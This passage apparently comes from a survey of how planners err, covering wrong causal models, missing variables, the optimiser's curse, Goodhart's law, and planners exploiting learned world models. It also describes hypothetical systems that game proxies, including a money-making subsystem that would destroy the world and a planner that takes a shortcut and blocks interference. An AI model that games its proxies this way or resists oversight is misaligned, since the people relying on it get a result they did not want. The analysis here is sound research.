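Of the 125 people with normal levels, 100 (80%) are healthy. Nobody with an abnormal level is healthy. Everyone who takes the supplement has a normal level, so the dieter puts their chance of being healthy at 0.8. Half of those who don't take it have a normal level, so the dieter puts their chance at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The dieter therefore expects the supplement to raise the chance of good health by 0.4, but in the table exactly half of the people who take it are healthy, as are exactly half of those who don't.

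The dieter has used the product rule for a single causal path, with a normal chemical level as the subgoal. The rule doesn't apply, because the chemical level doesn't screen off the supplement from health. Among people with normal levels, everyone who doesn't take the supplement is healthy, but only half of those who take it are.

The size of the error depends on how many people make it. If a share q of people take the supplement, it appears to raise the chance of good health by

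1 / (2 × (1 + q))

| Share taking the supplement | Share of people with normal levels who are healthy | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 67% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

As more people take the supplement, more unhealthy people have normal levels, so a normal level is weaker evidence of good health. If the cost is 0.4, the share of people taking it settles at 25%, where the apparent benefit equals the cost. For any cost k between 0.25 and 0.5, the share settles at (1 − 2k) / 2k. Spiegler calls this a personal equilibrium. People keep taking the supplement because of data that their own behaviour helps to produce. At a cost of 0.4, those who take it have an expected utility of 0.1, compared with 0.5 if they did nothing.

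Spiegler's 2014 draft of *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* has a similar example about public policy, in which government spending and low growth cause high public debt, but spending does not affect growth. A government that thinks debt causes low growth may cut social programmes it values without raising growth.

Spiegler assumes that the dieter has, in effect, an infinitely large sample, so the estimate of each link is already exact and more of the same data would make no difference. Directly comparing people who take the supplement with people who don't would help, but Spiegler suggests that this information may be hard to get, or that the dieter's model doesn't draw attention to it. The comparison also needs a reasonably large sample. With only ten people in each group, there is a 41% chance that the supplement group will happen to include more healthy people.

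The dieter could also check the independence that the believed graph implies, by comparing people with normal levels who do and don't take the supplement. This doesn't work for every wrong arrow. Two graphs can fit exactly the same sets of data if they connect the same pairs of variables and agree on where two unconnected causes share an effect. For example, observational data can't distinguish

supplement → chemical level → health

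from the same graph with both arrows reversed. A planner would need an experiment, or knowledge of which event comes first.

Spiegler's draft notes that adding arrows to a correct graph never biases beliefs, but leaving one out can. If the dieter's graph had an extra arrow from the supplement directly to health, it would fit the data perfectly and correctly predict that the supplement does nothing. But the arrow from chemical level to health would still be wrong. If a new drug normalised the level, the dieter would see that everyone with a normal level who doesn't take the supplement is healthy, and would expect the drug to guarantee good health. Each extra arrow also adds numbers that the planner has to estimate.

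Replanning is unlikely to expose the error if the agent monitors only the subgoal. The dieter takes the supplement, the chemical level becomes normal, and the plan appears to be working. An agent that tracked the goal itself would notice that only half of the people who take the supplement are healthy, when its model predicted 80%.

A planner that considered both graphs and optimized only for the worst case would refuse the supplement, because it might be worthless. But it would also refuse a supplement that worked, for as long as both graphs remained in the set. In this example, the independence check would show which graph to rule out. Where observational data can't distinguish the graphs, the planner has to experiment or accept the loss from refusing supplements that work.

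### A missing variable

A missing variable can hide a second path from an action to the goal, such as the path through tuition in the paid course example. Suppose a planner's model is a single chain from the course to the job to the debt. If the planner estimates the effect of the job from people who never took the course, it will predict that enrolling raises the chance of clearing the debt from 0.62 to 0.82, but enrolling actually lowers that chance to 0.52.

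Data from people who did take the course doesn't necessarily correct this. Suppose half of the people in the records enrolled, at random. Among those who got the job, 68% cleared their debt, and among those who didn't, 43% did. The chain then gives

With the course: 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.43 ≈ 0.63

Without the course: 0.3 × 0.68 + 0.7 × 0.43 ≈ 0.51

The estimated benefit is smaller, about 0.12, but the planner still recommends a course that makes things worse. It would make the same mistake even with unlimited records of this kind.

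A direct comparison in the records shows that people who enrolled cleared their debts less often than those who didn't. The planner can discover this without knowing about tuition, by comparing its chain's predictions with the overall result. The direct comparison is reliable here because people enrolled at random. If people with richer families were more likely to enrol, the course might look helpful in this comparison too.

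Replanning helps if the harm shows up early and the agent can still avoid most of it. A student who checks their bank balance after the first term may be able to leave before paying for the second. Replanning doesn't help if the whole fee is due on the first day, or if the harm appears years later. A side effect on something outside the model is even harder to detect, because the model makes no prediction about it that an observation could contradict.

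A set of models can allow for variables that nobody has thought of, even though it can't list them. The planner could add an arrow from the course directly to the debt and give it an unknown effect between −d and +d. The path through the job raises the chance of clearing the debt by 0.2, so the total effect lies between 0.2 − d and 0.2 + d. If d is 0.1, the planner mistakenly enrols, because even the worst case in its range is an improvement, but the true effect of tuition is −0.3. If d is 0.3, the total ranges from −0.1 to 0.5, which includes the true value but doesn't show whether the course helps. A planner that allowed this much uncertainty for every action might never find one it could recommend. The method is more useful when the known benefit is large compared with any plausible hidden effect.

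The missing variable can also be a common cause of the action and the result, like the severity of illness in the hospital example. Spiegler's 2017 lectures include a model of politicians whose reforms do nothing. An economic indicator rises by a steady amount each period, apart from temporary shocks, and the public attributes any change to the most recent reform. If the steady rise is 1 and a shock has just lowered the indicator by 4, the indicator should rise by 5 in the next period, as the shock passes and the usual growth continues. Politicians do best by acting after bad shocks, because they get the credit for the recovery.

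Someone who studied the history of such reforms using a model without the shocks would conclude that the reforms work. A longer history would make the evidence look stronger, because politicians would keep acting after bad shocks. Adding the shocks to the model would correct the error, because the indicator recovers from a bad shock just as fast when nobody acts.

However, adding variables isn't always safe. In *Behavioral Causal Inference*, Spiegler considers decision makers who have long-run data and try to correct for common causes, but hold the wrong variables constant. They can still misjudge the effects of their actions, and he derives upper limits on how much worse off this leaves them.

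A randomised trial removes the need to choose such variables. A trial that followed people for ten years and recorded their debts would measure the full effect of enrolling in the course, including the effect of tuition. A two-year trial that recorded only whether people had found better-paid jobs would show a large benefit, because it would not measure the harm.

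## Why search favours plans it overestimates

A planner's estimates can be right on average and still be too high for the plan it chooses. An estimate may be high because the plan is good or because the error is positive, and choosing the highest estimate selects for both. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

### The optimiser's curse

Their simplest example has three options, all with a true value of zero. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 and gets 0. The overestimate grows with the number of plans:

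| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

These figures are for independent errors. Plans that share steps also share errors, which raise or lower all the estimates together and so don't affect which plan is chosen. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the overestimate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, to 0.77 for ten plans.

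In this example, the agent loses nothing by its choice because the options are equally good. When the options differ in value, it may also choose the wrong one. Both problems shrink as the true values move apart, but the disappointment shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction shows that if the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 originally reported. At two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21.

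Overestimating a plan can do harm even when it is the best one available. If the person in debt compares ten courses and borrows against the income they expect from the one that looks best, they may borrow too much. They may also enrol when no course is worth its fee.

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about a plan's value and combine it with what the agent knew beforehand. Suppose the true values of plans of a certain kind are normally distributed with mean m and variance τ², and that an estimate V has an error variance of σ². By Bayes' rule, the corrected estimate is

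m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (V − m)

The less reliable the estimate, the closer the correction moves it to the mean. In a constructed example, such plans have a mean value of 50 and a standard deviation of 10:

| | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar plan | 60 | 5 | 58 |
| Novel plan | 70 | 20 | 54 |

The correction reverses the choice because the novel plan's estimate is much less reliable. If all the estimates were equally reliable, the correction would leave their order unchanged and only lower the agent's expectations.

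*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a case where the correction helps much more. True values have a mean of 0 (in the simplest version) and a standard deviation of 1, and each measurement is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A measurement of 9 then almost certainly means a true value of −1, since a true value of 19 is practically impossible. A measurement of −8 means a true value of 2, so the option with the lower measurement is better.

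If the prior and the error sizes are right, the corrected estimate for the chosen plan is right on average, however many plans the agent compares. But the agent must first obtain both. Readers of the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it is often unclear which prior to use, and that a bad one just produces more bad estimates.

An agent can estimate the prior from the plans themselves. If the estimates for 100 plans have a variance of 5, and errors account for 4 of that, the true values have a variance of about 1, and the agent should move each estimate four-fifths of the way to the mean. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) uses a more flexible version for online experiments, where the size of the correction can vary between experiments. Estimating the prior from other plans works less well for a plan unlike any of them. Demski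 and Garrabrant add that the Bayesian calculation is often too hard to carry out, and that a prior may not account for the flaws in a plan that a search has optimised to look good by that same prior.

### Planners that exploit learned models

Random errors of equal size make a longer search less rewarding than it appears, but not harmful. With normally distributed values and errors, comparing more plans still raises the average true value of the chosen plan. A longer search can make the result worse if a few plans have very large errors, because it is more likely to find those plans.

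*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) shows this with learned world models, which are neural networks that predict the results of a robot's actions. The planner looks for actions whose predicted result is closest to an image of the goal. A common method samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to that image, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats the process 30 times.

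Tian and colleagues ran the planner's current plan in a simulator after every round. On a task that requires going through a door between two rooms, the success rate dropped from 0.56 after 11 rounds to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. They tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%.

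An obvious remedy is to forbid actions outside the range in the training data. With this restriction, the planner later lost 37% of the problems it had solved on the door task, down from 52%. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16% because most of the actions were already within the range and the model mispredicted their combined effect.

Some planners overestimate their plans without exploiting the model in this way. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares several planners on a navigation task. When planning ten steps ahead, they all overestimated reward by nearly the same amount, between 2.05 and 2.19 units. A planner that combined gradient-based search with sampling was no more prone to exploit the model than one that used sampling alone. Some optimism was expected anyway, because the training method deliberately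 favoured high estimates of future reward.

The problem can also affect the choice of subgoals. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a high-level planner chooses a sequence of macro-actions, each standing for several ordinary actions. The states it predicts along the way become subgoals for a low-level planner. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the high-level search exploits errors in such a planner's model, choosing macro-actions with a low predicted final cost but poor intermediate steps. When the search stayed close to macro-actions that the training data could have produced, its subgoals better matched states the robot could reach.

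*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines how far a planner can avoid such errors in principle. It calls a model exploitable if the model and the real world rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For finite Markov decision processes, it proves that such a pair exists whenever the agent can vary its policy continuously, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or either the model or the real world ranks them all equally. However, the two policies may differ negligibly in value, and a search may never find them.

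The more useful result is about large disagreements. Suppose that each step's reward is between 0 and 1, that each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, and that the model's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most d. The model and the world can't each prefer a different policy by more than g if

1 / (1 − γ) < √(g / d)

The left side is the effective planning horizon. If g is 1 and d is 0.01, the rule gives a limit of 10 steps, and the exact limit is 11. Planning ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

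### Inferring actions from success

A planner can also favour the wrong plan even when its model is exactly right. This happens in some methods that treat planning as inference. They assume that the agent succeeded and work out which actions it probably took.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains the standard version. It adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable for success to the model and makes success more likely the higher the reward. For a single decision, success has probability proportional to e^U, where U is the utility of the outcome. If the agent had no initial preference among the actions, the probability of each action given success is proportional to the average of e^U over that action's possible outcomes.

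Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed 5 and a gamble with a 0.2 chance of 10 and a 0.8 chance of nothing.

| | Sure 5 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 5 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Average of e^U | e⁵ ≈ 148 | 0.2 × e¹⁰ + 0.8 × e⁰ ≈ 4,406 |
| e to the power of the expected utility | e⁵ ≈ 148 | e² ≈ 7.4 |

Conditioning on success favours the gamble by about 30 to 1, although its expected utility is less than half that of the alternative. If the agent took the gamble and succeeded, it almost certainly won, so the calculation mostly ignores the cases where it loses.

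Levine describes this as assuming that the agent has some control over chance, with a penalty for using it. In the example, the logarithm of the gamble's weight is 8.39, which is the value of a win (10) minus 1.61, the logarithm of 1/0.2. The agent evaluates the gamble as if it could guarantee a win by taking a penalty of 1.61. The all-outcomes version of FF-Replan has the same kind of error, but with no penalty for choosing the outcome.

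The result also depends on the scale of the utilities, which doesn't affect a choice by expected utility. With payoffs of 0.5 and 1, conditioning on success would slightly favour the sure option, but with payoffs of 50 and 100 it would overwhelmingly favour the gamble.

The repair is to let the agent choose only its own actions. Levine looks for the policy whose histories come closest to the successful ones, but requires the starting state and the effects of actions to keep their true probabilities. The value of taking action a in state s changes from

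Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[e^V(s′)]

to

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the value of the next state. The agent now averages over what might happen before comparing its options, so the table's last row applies. The sure 5 is favoured by about 20 to 1.

The agent still takes the gamble about 5% of the time, because Levine's method also rewards it for varying its actions. Scaling up the utilities makes this rarer. When actions have deterministic effects, the two formulas are identical and no repair is needed.

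The repair assumes that the agent knows the true probabilities. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) criticises Levine's framework and discusses a modified version, K-learning, for controlling a system whose behaviour the agent still has to learn.

### Subgoals as proxies

An agent that pursues a subgoal is optimising a proxy, something it can measure or plan for more easily than the goal itself. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking the goal it stands in for once people optimise it hard.

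Suppose the person in debt adopts the subgoal of having as much money in the bank as possible by December, to use for repayments. They have 100 possible plans. Ninety-nine are ordinary, such as working extra shifts, and raise amounts spread evenly between 1,000 and 4,000. The other is a loan that brings in 5,000 but adds 5,500 to their debt. They look at a random sample of the plans and choose the one that raises the most money.

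| Plans considered | Average amount raised | Average reduction in debt after repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,525 | 2,470 |
| 10 | 3,877 | 3,327 |
| 50 | 4,485 | 1,735 |
| 100 | 5,000 | −500 |

The more plans a person considers, the more money the chosen plan always raises. At first this also reduces the debt, but someone who considers every plan is certain to find the loan and end up owing more. The person estimates exactly how much each plan raises, so the harm comes entirely from the choice of subgoal.

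Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law:

- **Regressional:** the proxy is an imperfect measure of the goal, which leads to the optimiser's curse.
- **Causal:** the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain, and normalising the dieter's blood chemistry doesn't improve their health.
- **Extremal:** a strong search reaches unusual cases, such as the loan, where the usual relation between proxy and goal fails.
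- **Adversarial:** another agent manipulates the proxy.

The last of these can arise inside a single agent. If an agent that wants to save the world gives the subgoal of making money to a subsystem that cares only about money, the two have different goals. The subsystem might propose plans that seem only to make money but would destroy the world to make more of it. For the same reason, an agent that builds houses shouldn't create a subsystem that cares only about stairs.

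Demski and Garrabrant want subgoals to "point back" to the main goal, so that the subsystem values stairs only as part of a house. But a subsystem given the whole goal faces the whole house-building problem, so the agent has not made the problem any simpler. The agent can partly address this by using the larger task to assign values to the states in which a subtask may end. The subsystem can then account for what matters later without being given the whole problem. However, these values have to cover every relevant effect. If the values for the December subgoal include only the bank balance, the loan still looks best.

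### Limiting the search

If a strong search leads the agent to harmful plans, the agent could search less. Stopping early would have helped on the door task, but Tian and colleagues could identify the best stopping point only after carrying out the plans.

A quantiliser draws plans from a trusted source, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction f instead of taking the best. If the proxy overestimates plans from the trusted source by c on average, it overestimates the quantiliser's choice by at most c/f on average. It reaches c/f in the worst case, when all of the overestimation is in the top fraction.

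The money-raising plans are such a case. The loan raises 5,000 but leaves the person 500 worse off, an error of 5,500, so the average error over 100 plans is 55. A quantiliser that picks from the top ten has an expected error of 55/0.1 = 550. The quantiliser reduces the debt by 3,440 on average, whereas always choosing the plan that raises the most increases the debt by 500.

Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent would find a trusted source of plans, estimate c or choose f. Lowering f seems to improve performance until the method fails, perhaps suddenly. Risk also accumulates over repeated choices. The quantiliser still takes the loan 10% of the time. If each of 20 subgoals carried a similar risk, it would avoid every such mistake only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

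The forum post *Hierarchical planning* suggests that a hierarchy alone can limit the search. It describes "context agents", which plan in many small models called contexts. Choosing an action in one context sets the goal for the next. For example, "go to the store" is an action in the context of getting groceries and becomes the goal in a context whose actions include "put on my shoes". After each physical action, the agent starts again from the top of the hierarchy.

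A planner told to "do good things" might find an easy result that technically counts as good, and stop anyone from interfering. A context agent given the same instruction could move to a context for choosing a cause, then to one for curing malaria, and then actually cure malaria. Harmful shortcuts don't appear among its options, just as someone told to "get some groceries" doesn't normally think of robbing the neighbours. The post compares this to a quantiliser.

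A commenter objected that this amounts to telling the agent not to think creatively. The post's author replied that the agent could still choose an action such as "design a new solution", or find surprising answers within a complicated context. This freedom also limits the protection, since a strong search inside one context can exploit that context's goal. The contexts must also contain a lot of knowledge about how people normally do things. Restarting from the top helps only if the top-level model can represent the harm that a lower-level plan would cause.

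### Re-checking against the top goal

Like C-BURIDAN, the agent can instead judge each complete plan by the top-level goal, which would rule out the loan. But if this check uses the same model, it repeats the model's errors. Tian and colleagues tested whether the predicted cost could distinguish plans that failed from plans that worked. It scored 0.51 on the door task and 0.55 on the cube task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

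Re-testing the chosen plan works better. If the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate from ten equally good ones and then tests it again independently, the second estimate is right on average. If it instead re-tested three finalists and chose by the new estimates alone, it would again overestimate its choice, though by less (0.85 on average).

When the agent can't run many real tests, it can use a check with different weaknesses. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the robot's action from two successive predicted states. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't match. On the door task, this raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 0.39 to 0.76, compared with 0.56 from stopping at the best moment. It added at most 3.1% to the planning time across the models they tested. But because the check becomes part of the score that the planner optimises, a stronger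 search might find flawed plans that also pass the check.

### Penalising uncertainty

Another approach subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's estimated value. With a penalty of one standard deviation, the familiar plan in the earlier example scores 60 − 5 = 55 and the novel one 70 − 20 = 50. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) notes that planners learning from a fixed dataset use this kind of pessimism to guard against errors in their models. One such method treats any poorly understood transition as a dead end.

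The penalty makes the agent reject some good plans just because they are unfamiliar, and it helps only if the agent can tell where its model is unreliable. In Tian and colleagues' tests, measures of how unusual a predicted result looked were little better than guessing, because the model predicted realistic endings for the plans that failed.

An agent that can tolerate some failures can use them to correct its model. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a robot arm's planner learned to exploit a model's false prediction that a cube would stick to the arm even after a missed grasp. The researchers ran the planner, retrained the model on what actually happened, then retrained the planner. On the harder problems, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with that model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. They could not say when a retrained planner would find new errors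 to exploit.
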